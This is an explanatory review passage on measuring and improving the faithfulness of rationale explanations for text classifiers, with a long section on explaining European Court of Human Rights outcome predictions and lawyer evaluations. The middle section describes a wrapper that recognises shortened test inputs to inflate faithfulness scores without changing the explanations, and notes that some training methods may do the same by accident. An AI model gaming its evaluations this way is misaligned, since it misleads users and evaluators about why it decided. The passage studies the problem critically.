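### Passing gradients through the extractor

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, let the faithfulness penalties train the extractor as well. Their method estimates how the token scores should change by comparing two masks:

estimated gradient = mask(s + noise) − mask(s − λg + noise)

Here s contains the token scores, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask, and "mask" selects the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose the extractor can select one token. If "judge" scores 0.5 and "sister" scores 0.6, it selects "sister". If g is −0.3 for "judge" and +0.2 for "sister", including "judge" would lower the loss. If we ignore the noise and set λ to 1, the adjusted scores are 0.8 for "judge" and 0.4 for "sister", so the second mask selects "judge". The estimated gradient is then −1 for "judge" and +1 for "sister". Training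 moves in the opposite direction, raising the score of "judge" and lowering that of "sister". The paper has a plus sign before λg, which is probably a misprint because it would favour masks with a higher loss. The software chooses λ automatically.

The researchers trained REFER with human rationales, with the faithfulness penalties, and with both.

| Dataset | Training | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Accuracy or F1 |
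|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Human rationales | 0.177 | 0.313 | 87.8 |
| | Faithfulness penalties | 0.000 | 0.305 | 90.7 |
| | Both | 0.040 | 0.309 | 91.1 |
| Common-sense questions | Human rationales | 0.210 | 0.183 | 61.4 |
| | Faithfulness penalties | 0.000 | 0.280 | 63.2 |
| | Both | 0.149 | 0.121 | 64.2 |

Without human rationales, REFER's sufficiency was far better than UNIREX's, but its comprehensiveness was slightly lower on both datasets. On the common-sense questions, adding the faithfulness penalties to human supervision lowered comprehensiveness from 0.183 to 0.121. A sufficiency of 0.000 is normal for select-then-predict models, whose predictors read only the rationale. For a classifier that also reads the full text, it would mean that the rest of the text makes no difference, on average, to the classifier's confidence.

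The abstract claims that REFER's best version improved on earlier methods by 11% on sentence pairs and 3% on the common-sense questions, using the same combined measure as UNIREX. The detailed results do not support the 3% improvement, because on those questions REFER scores 0.808 and the best version of UNIREX scores 0.813.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also tested REFER on sentence pairs designed to mislead classifiers that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences agree because they share words. Training with human rationales and faithfulness penalties improved sufficiency on these pairs from 0.305 to 0.071 and comprehensiveness from 0.272 to 0.320. Accuracy changed only from 67.1% to 66.1%, so the classifier was probably still using the shortcuts, although its explanations looked much more faithful.

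### Why a smoother classifier may be easier to explain

Another approach uses a penalty that makes the classifier's output change more smoothly and does not depend on the rationale. Gradient-based attribution scores reflect the effect of very small changes to the input, whereas removing a word is a large change. When the output has small, rapid fluctuations, the scores can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a word.

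Suppose a classifier's output depends on one word as follows, where x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing:

output = 0.5x + 0.02 × sin(50x)

Removing the word lowers the output by 0.49. The gradient at x = 1 is 0.5 + cos(50) = 1.46, with the angle in radians, so input × gradient gives the word a score about three times the effect of removing it. The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.02, which is too little to notice in the classifier's predictions. Without the ripple, the score and the effect of removal would both be exactly 0.5.

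*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) used two penalties that discourage such ripples. An input-gradient penalty adds the size of the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the word embeddings to the training loss. Virtual adversarial training searches for the small change to the embeddings that alters the output most, then penalises the change in output. Both can flatten the real slope of 0.5 along with the ripple, making the classifier less responsive to every word.

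The researchers combined these penalties with a third, which also needs no human rationales. It masks the tokens that integrated gradients ranks lowest and trains the classifier's attention to match the attribution scores on both the original and the masked text. Training took 2.1 times as long as usual.

The table shows their results for BERT classifiers on three of the six datasets. DeepLIFT is an attribution method that compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. The scores are normalised, so higher is better for both.

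| Reviews | Ranking | Sufficiency, before → after | Comprehensiveness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | Random | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.26 → 0.43 |
| | DeepLIFT | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.52 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | Random | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.16 → 0.17 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.36 → 0.53 | 0.24 → 0.32 |
| | DeepLIFT | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.62 |
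| Musical instruments | Random | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.16 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.17 → 0.58 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
| | DeepLIFT | 0.21 → 0.82 | 0.29 → 0.56 |

On the film reviews, both attribution methods improved much more than random words did. On the musical instrument reviews, integrated gradients gained 0.41 in sufficiency, but random words gained 0.36, so nearly all of that improvement came from a change in the classifier that raised sufficiency for any choice of words. DeepLIFT's gains there are more convincing, because its advantage over random words grew from 0.05 to 0.30 in sufficiency and from 0.03 to 0.40 in comprehensiveness.

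An ablation on the film review sentences separated the penalties for smoothness from the attention penalty. These are the scores for DeepLIFT:

| Training | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Attention penalty only | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Smoothness penalties only | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| All penalties | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Smoothness accounts for most of the improvement. The ablation does not separate the effect of the input-gradient penalty from that of adversarial training.

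Two further tests do not depend on the classifier's response to missing words. Li and colleagues trained four classifiers from different random starting points and compared the 25% of tokens that scaled attention ranked highest in each. The average overlap between two classifiers (shared tokens divided by tokens in either set) rose from 0.36 to 0.49. This suggests the scores depend less on chance, although two classifiers that use different words should have different rationales.

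For the second test, they trained new classifiers on the selected words alone, following the FRESH method. These classifiers scored 0.4 to 3.5 F1 points higher on all six datasets when the DeepLIFT rationales came from the smoother classifiers. The smoother classifiers' training had therefore changed which words DeepLIFT selected, and the new selections contained more information about the label. This shows that more than the removal scores had changed, but it does not prove that the smoother classifiers relied on those words.

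### Making shortened texts familiar

Unlike the methods so far, training on randomly masked text is used to improve the test itself. It trains the classifier on shortened texts like those in the test, which may raise or lower the scores.

Suppose a classifier has trained on many court cases with random words hidden, always with the correct label as its target. If the court found a violation in 60% of the cases whose visible words are about an arrest and a sister, the best prediction for that fragment is 0.60. Subtracting this from the full-text probability of 0.90 then shows that the hidden words account for 0.30 of the classifier's confidence.

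*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* applies this to RoBERTa, which was originally trained to predict masked words. The paper reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets, whereas the similar training by Hase and colleagues slightly lowered accuracy. It first builds a classifier on which the test is valid and then looks for good explanations, while researchers usually choose an attribution method first and then look for a way to test it. Each test needs only another run of the same classifier, so researchers can search directly for the order of masking that scores best. This search is circular, like other methods that optimise their own test, but the classifier has at least learned to handle the masked texts it receives.

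### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia and three co-authors show how far a classifier's reaction to shortened texts can distort the scores. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. The researchers built a wrapper, a program that sits around an existing classifier and decides how to answer each input:

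1. An attribution method selects the top 10% of tokens in every training text, which gives three versions of each: the original, the rationale and the complement.
2. A second BERT network, the detector, learns to tell these versions apart, and to recognise which label the original classifier had predicted for the text. With two labels it distinguishes five cases.
3. If the detector recognises an original text, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier and returns the usual answer.
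4. If it recognises a rationale for some label, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 1.
5. If it recognises a complement, the wrapper gives the label a probability of 0.

For the Norvian paragraph, the wrapper would still output 0.90 on the full text, and the rationale would still be the two sentences about the detention. But the probability would rise from 0.84 to 1 for the rationale and fall from 0.55 to 0 for the complement. Sufficiency would improve from 0.06 to −0.10 and comprehensiveness from 0.35 to 0.90. No classifier could do better, because comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals p(rationale) − p(complement), which cannot exceed 1.

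The table gives the results on film reviews, where F1 was 92.4 both with and without the wrapper. The paper reverses the sign of sufficiency, but the table uses the usual sign, so lower is better.

| Ranking | Sufficiency, before → after | Comprehensiveness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.26 → 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.38 → 0.82 |
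| Random | 0.06 → −0.12 | 0.01 → 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random words had a higher comprehensiveness than LIME had without it. Comprehensiveness rose most because it had the most room to improve. The original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average when it received only the complement, and the wrapper reduced this to 1.6%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME with the wrapper reached the maximum difference of 1.00. (The paper prints identical scores for random words on both datasets, so one set may be a copying error.)

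The scores accurately describe how the wrapped classifier responds to fragments, but a user wants to know what drove the decision on the full text, where the wrapper only calls the original classifier. The experiment shows that the scores can change completely while the property they are meant to measure stays the same.

### Which methods the objection reaches

Few developers would build such a wrapper on purpose, but ordinary training might produce a milder version by accident.

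UNIREX and REFER are the most at risk of raising faithfulness scores without making rationales more faithful. Their classifiers receive rationales and complements during training, and the penalties favour high confidence on rationales and low confidence on complements, whatever the reason. A classifier could therefore satisfy them by learning to recognise texts with key words missing. The high comprehensiveness of random and unmarked words in the UNIREX experiments and the good sufficiency on hate speech are consistent with this explanation. It is probably not the whole explanation, because integrated gradients still had clearly better sufficiency than the alternatives. REFER can also select better words, so some of its gain may be genuine. The singularity penalty on human rights cases has the same weakness as UNIREX, because it also trains a classifier's confidence on its own rationales.

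Editing complete texts could distinguish between the two explanations. If the rationale for a film review is "wonderful", a researcher could replace only that word with "ordinary". The edited review is still a normal text, so a habit learned from fragments should not affect the result. If UNIREX has made the classifier rely more on its rationales, its confidence should fall more than an ordinary classifier's when each has its own rationale replaced.

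The objection barely applies to the smoothness penalties of Li and colleagues. These never use a rationale or a complement, so the classifier cannot learn to recognise either from them. The FRESH experiment also shows that the selected words changed. Their attention penalty does use masked texts, but it trains the attention weights, not the classifier's confidence, and it contributed little by itself. The more serious problem is that smoothing may change the range of attainable scores, as the results for random words on musical instrument reviews suggest.

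The objection does not apply to post-hoc extraction when the classifier received only ordinary training, because that training did not teach it how to react to the test. It also largely does not apply to the training that Doi and colleagues gave language models, because that training targeted the models' quotations and not their reactions to redacted texts. Both methods can still select words that exploit a quirk in how a model reacts to redacted texts.

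Training on randomly masked texts discourages the wrapper's behaviour. The masks do not depend on any rationale and the target is always the correct label, so a classifier that answered 0 for every complement would have a high loss whenever the remaining words still indicated the label. However, a dishonest developer could still put a wrapper around a classifier trained this way, and a user who saw only its sufficiency and comprehensiveness could not detect it.

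## Rationales for court judgments judged by lawyers

A faithful rationale can still be useless to a lawyer. In the Norvian case, the model may have used the word "Norvia", but that word has no legal relevance. The eleven months in custody are relevant because they bear on the right to liberty, but they do not justify the outcome by themselves, since long detention can be lawful. A justification must also include the lack of judicial review and a legal rule that connects both facts to a violation. Removal tests measure only what the model used, so someone with legal training has to judge relevance and justification.

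Namazov and colleagues computed faithfulness scores for two post-hoc rationale extraction methods and asked a lawyer to assess the passages that the methods selected. They first built a new dataset because most of the "no violation" labels in an older one were wrong.

### Wrong labels and the cues they create

The European Court of Human Rights declares about 90% of applications inadmissible, for instance because the applicant missed a deadline or had not first tried the national courts. In those cases the court never examines whether the state violated a right. A dataset that Chalkidis and two colleagues released in 2019 nevertheless labels many of these cases "no violation". It also gives that label to some cases in which the court found a violation, because the labelling relied on keywords missing from some of the court's conclusions.

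The table adds up the counts that Namazov and colleagues give for the training, development and test cases.

| Dataset | Labelled "no violation" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2019 | 5,263 | 1,143 | 78% |
| Released in 2021 | 1,045 | 1,005 | 4% |

Chalkidis and colleagues used the 2021 dataset to compare penalties. The errors do not affect that comparison, because the classifiers predicted which articles the applicants alleged had been violated, and those allegations do not depend on the court's later decision.

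The 2021 labels may also be incomplete. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) checked 50 cases by hand and found that the court's public database omitted some allegations, usually secondary ones, in about a quarter of them. If the 2021 labels came from the same database fields, a model would be marked wrong for correctly detecting an omitted allegation. This would affect all the penalties in much the same way, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

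T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, showed that a classifier trained on the 2019 labels can learn to associate the word "represented" and low paragraph numbers with "no violation". Almost every inadmissible case in that dataset begins with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases this information is in an earlier part of the judgment, which the dataset omits, so their paragraph numbers start higher.

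Classifiers used both the word "represented" and the paragraph numbers as signals. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation flipped the prediction. When the paragraph numbers were removed from the test cases, an ordinary classifier's macro-F1 fell from 81 to 51, little better than guessing. A rationale consisting of the word "represented" would have been faithful to such a classifier.

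### Penalising irrelevant cues

T.Y.S.S and colleagues then tried to stop the classifier from using such cues. They trained simple decision trees to predict the outcome from single words and short phrases, removed the words the trees relied on, and repeated the process to find more. A lawyer sorted the resulting list into legally meaningful words and irrelevant ones. This took the lawyer far less time than marking rationales in hundreds of cases.

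Next they added helper networks, which try to recover irrelevant information from the classifier's internal encoding of a case. One helper predicts which state the complaint is against, another the length of the text, and a third which of the irrelevant words it contains. The helpers train to get better at this, while the classifier trains on

classification loss − λ × helpers' loss

The classifier's loss falls when the helpers do badly, so training pushes it towards an encoding that does not reveal the country, the length or the irrelevant words. In the Norvian case, this should make the classifier less able to react to "Norvia".

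To measure the effect, the researchers scored the paragraphs with integrated gradients and compared the top-ranked ones with those a lawyer had marked. The table gives the agreement as R-precision.

| Prediction task | Random paragraphs | Ordinary classifier | Paragraph numbers removed | All helpers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any article was violated | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Which articles were alleged | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
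| Which articles were violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Which alleged articles were violated | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

The ordinary classifier's choice of paragraphs was hardly better than random on the first task, which contains the mislabelled cases. The helpers improved agreement on every task and changed the main F1 score by only −1.0 to +1.3 points compared with the ordinary classifier. However, each row is based on at most 50 cases and has a standard error of about three points. The gain from adding the helpers was statistically significant at the 5% level in three of the four rows.

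These gains are more credible than those from explanation regularisation, because the penalty never used the attribution scores or the marked paragraphs. But agreement stayed below 50% throughout. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect that the classifier came to rely on other irrelevant cues that their method did not find. The section on the facts may contain such cues. Court staff draft it during the proceedings and finalise it only after the judges have decided, so its wording may reflect the outcome.

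### A new classifier and its faithfulness scores

For the new dataset, Namazov and colleagues collected about 390,000 records from the court's database, up to December 2025, and kept 89,000 usable documents in English. A legal expert helped define filters to exclude inadmissible cases and others that the court did not decide on their merits. The filters left 15,221 cases with a violation and only 1,573 without one. Their experiments used all the cases without a violation and an equal number with a violation.

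The classifier is based on LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts. It reads each case in pieces of up to 512 tokens and combines them. Its F1 was 0.77, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. It did better on Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life (0.83), than on Article 6, the right to a fair trial (0.76).

The researchers then extracted rationales with MaRC, which optimises a mask, and with instance-specific selection, which picks the best candidate from several attribution methods. To adapt the second method to long cases, they let it select several passages instead of one and required each passage to contain at least five consecutive tokens.

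The table shows some of the results. The first two scores are normalised, so higher is better for both.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 from the rationale (higher is better) | F1 from the complement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Scaled attention | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
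| Instance-specific selection | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC has by far the best faithfulness scores, although it searches for masks that do well on nearly the same quantities that these scores measure. According to the study's length statistics, MaRC selected about 520 tokens per test case and instance-specific selection about 570, so selecting more text does not explain MaRC's better scores. The sufficiency of instance-specific selection is barely above that of random passages, so its rationales cannot be called faithful in that sense.

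Attention has one of the worst sufficiency scores but a higher F1 than MaRC. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to which predictions change, MaRC's F1 of 0.58 means that its rationales alone reproduced the original label in roughly 65% of cases. The same estimate for attention is about 93%. The F1 and sufficiency results are compatible because a rationale can preserve the label while the classifier's confidence drops sharply. But a lawyer who wants to know whether the selected text leads the classifier to the same answer would prefer the attention rationales.

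Masking random passages also lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, although most of each case's text presumably remained. This suggests that the classifier performs poorly on masked text of any kind, and this effect may account for part of every score in the table.

The remove-and-retrain test reversed the ranking of the two main methods. Masking the tokens chosen by instance-specific selection lowered the retrained classifier's performance more than masking those chosen by MaRC. One possible reason is that MaRC fits its selection closely to the original classifier, which this test replaces. The researchers did not mask tokens with strongly negative scores in the early rounds, which they note may make some methods look worse than they are.

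### What the lawyer found

Legal experts have rarely assessed extracted rationales. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliunaite, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024), which Namazov and colleagues cite, contains a qualitative analysis but did not involve legal experts.

Their own assessment covered ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. One lawyer, Expert A, read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported the finding. A second lawyer, Expert B, then received only the selected passages from each case, in three versions: Expert A's, MaRC's and those from instance-specific selection. Expert B answered two questions about each version:

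- Do the passages, taken together, support the conclusion that there was a violation?
- Do they contain more or less all the information needed to reach that conclusion?

The first question mainly concerns legal relevance, and the second comes closer to justification. In the study, "sufficient" describes a positive answer to the second question and is unrelated to the sufficiency score.

Expert B answered no to both questions in seven of the ten cases for MaRC and in nine of the ten for instance-specific selection. Many passages were hard to understand. They included nouns without a verb, such as "non-enforcement (section 74)", part of a date ("000.8. on 28") and a bare list of case numbers. Others broke off just before the important words. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, a passage stopped before the national constitutional court's conclusion about the applicant's right to a hearing.

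*Vassallo v. Hungary* shows how differently a lawyer and MaRC select text. A father living in Spain wanted the Hungarian authorities to return his children, whom their mother had kept in Hungary. Expert A marked the complete account of the family's life in Spain, the mother's decision to stay in Hungary and the first court orders for the children's return. MaRC selected pieces of the same account, such as "february 2017 the applicant filed an application for the return of".

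Over the ten cases, Expert A marked 91 passages totalling 3,959 tokens, while MaRC selected 168 totalling 5,183. The passages averaged 44 and 31 tokens respectively, so MaRC's were not extremely short. They differed more in where they started and ended. Expert A marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them and kept the events in order, which matters in fair-trial cases because a lawyer has to follow the procedure from one court to the next. Namazov and colleagues describe the human rationales as far more sufficient, but do not say how many of the ten were sufficient.

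Because some passages were cut off, it is unclear whether the methods found the wrong facts or presented the right facts badly. Extending every passage to the nearest full sentence and asking the lawyer again could help answer this. Earlier results suggest that whole sentences would solve only part of the problem. Chalkidis and colleagues selected complete paragraphs, yet only about half of their models' top choices matched the expert's.

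### What ten cases can show

Ten cases are enough to show that these methods often fail. If MaRC fails in seven of ten cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is 35% to 93%. With nine failures, the interval is 55% to nearly 100%.

The same data cannot show that MaRC is the better method, because its result differs from that of instance-specific selection by two cases. Even if the verdicts differed only in those two cases and favoured MaRC in both, chance alone would produce an equally one-sided result half the time.

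Some support also comes from an earlier exercise in which four legal experts, while developing the guidelines, judged each selected passage separately in five other cases. By majority vote, only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages supported the outcome, and 8 of the 170 from instance-specific selection. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for the other method. The general verdict therefore does not depend on one person's judgement. The researchers later dropped the question about single passages because one passage alone gives so little information about the outcome.

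Some features of the main assessment may have favoured the human rationales. Expert A knew that the court had found a violation and could look for facts that supported it. The examples in the study show the methods' passages in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation and markers in place of apostrophes, while Expert A's passages look like normal text. Expert B could probably tell them apart and may have found the methods' passages harder to read because of their formatting rather than the choice of text.

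The ten cases also cover only two articles, and none has a "no violation" outcome. All involve the same classifier, which is wrong almost a quarter of the time. A rationale may therefore be poor because the method misrepresents the classifier's reasons or because those reasons are themselves poor, and the lawyer's verdict doesn't show which. The researchers say the sample is small because the expert work cost thousands of euros.

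### Language models as judges

Because experts are expensive, Namazov and colleagues also asked language models the questions they had put to Expert B. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction for chance matters because Expert B rejected at least 16 of the 20 machine selections on both questions. A model that rejected every selection would have agreed with at least 80% of Expert B's verdicts, but its kappa would be 0.

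An earlier version of the study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and SaulLM, which specialises in law. Agreement with Expert B was highest for Llama on whether the passages were enough (0.29) and for SaulLM on whether they supported the outcome (0.23). With only 30 sets of passages, the confidence intervals extended down to 0.00 and −0.10, so even these results could be due to chance.

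The revised version uses the larger models Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), Mixtral and Gemma 2. In one setting, Mixtral and Gemma agreed closely on whether the passages were enough (kappa 0.87), but little on whether they supported the outcome (kappa 0.14). Even close agreement between models is no substitute for agreement with a lawyer, because the models may make the same mistakes.

A model and a lawyer can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. All three larger models agreed with Expert B that the passages from *Malayevy v. Russia* did not support finding a violation of Article 8. Expert B called the passages random words, whereas Gemma, in one setting, treated them as a readable account of a property dispute and an eviction and argued that such a dispute falls outside the article. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may do better, but they would still need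 to be compared with lawyers first.

### How far lawyers agree with each other

A comparison with one lawyer's rationale assumes that another lawyer would mark roughly the same text. Xu and colleagues tested this with two experts in human rights law, who independently marked relevant words in 40 cases. They marked each case once for every article the applicant alleged had been violated, which gave 76 pairs of markings. Unlike Expert A, these two did not know the outcomes and had to predict them.

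The average kappa between the two experts was only 0.24, and no pair exceeded 0.56. One expert marked an average of 485 words per allegation and the other 373. Of the possible reasons for the low agreement that Xu and colleagues tested, missing information about the allegation had the clearest effect. Average agreement was 0.09 for the secondary allegations that the court's database leaves out and 0.28 for the others. It was also lower for Article 6 (0.15) than for other articles (0.26). Article 6 contains several separate rights, and the experts had not been told which of them the applicant was relying on. Agreement was also lower for longer cases with more paragraphs.

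These reasons suggest that better instructions could raise agreement, but some disagreement would probably remain because the Convention is deliberately abstract and more than one legal argument can support the same outcome. The experts also reported that they sometimes chose the same facts but drew opposite conclusions from them, so even a lawyer's selection of relevant facts does not determine the outcome.

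Xu and colleagues next used integrated gradients to compare the attribution scores of several classifiers with the experts' rationales. On a scale that runs to 1, agreement was about 0.12 with one expert and 0.09 with the other. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.24, so the classifiers reached about half of that or less. Giving the classifiers the text of the relevant article raised micro-F1 from about 66 to 74 but left their agreement with the experts almost unchanged.

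In future tests, two or more lawyers should mark every case, and researchers should report each method's agreement with the lawyers alongside the lawyers' agreement with each other. Chalkidis and colleagues used 50 gold rationales marked by one expert. The R-precision scores for their penalties differed by a few points, so a second expert's markings might have changed the penalties' ranking.

### From relevant facts to a justified outcome

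Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a highlighted passage gives evidence for an outcome but does not explain how the evidence leads to that outcome. In the Norvian case, a lawyer would supply the missing step, such as the rule that a detained person is entitled to have a judge review the detention. The facts of the case do not contain that rule, so a passage selected from them cannot contain it.

*Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) explains predictions through precedent, the earlier judgments on which a court relies. It identifies the precedents that a model used and compares them with those that human judges used. The models predicted outcomes reasonably well but used precedent differently from judges. Explanations based on precedent are closer to legal reasoning than lists of facts are, but they must also be faithful to the model.

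EU law regulates some judicial uses of AI, though it does not require rationales in the technical sense. The 2024 text of the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if judicial authorities use them to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Under Article 86, people can also demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Regulation 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including the judicial ones, now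 apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the 2027 date may not apply to the right to an explanation.
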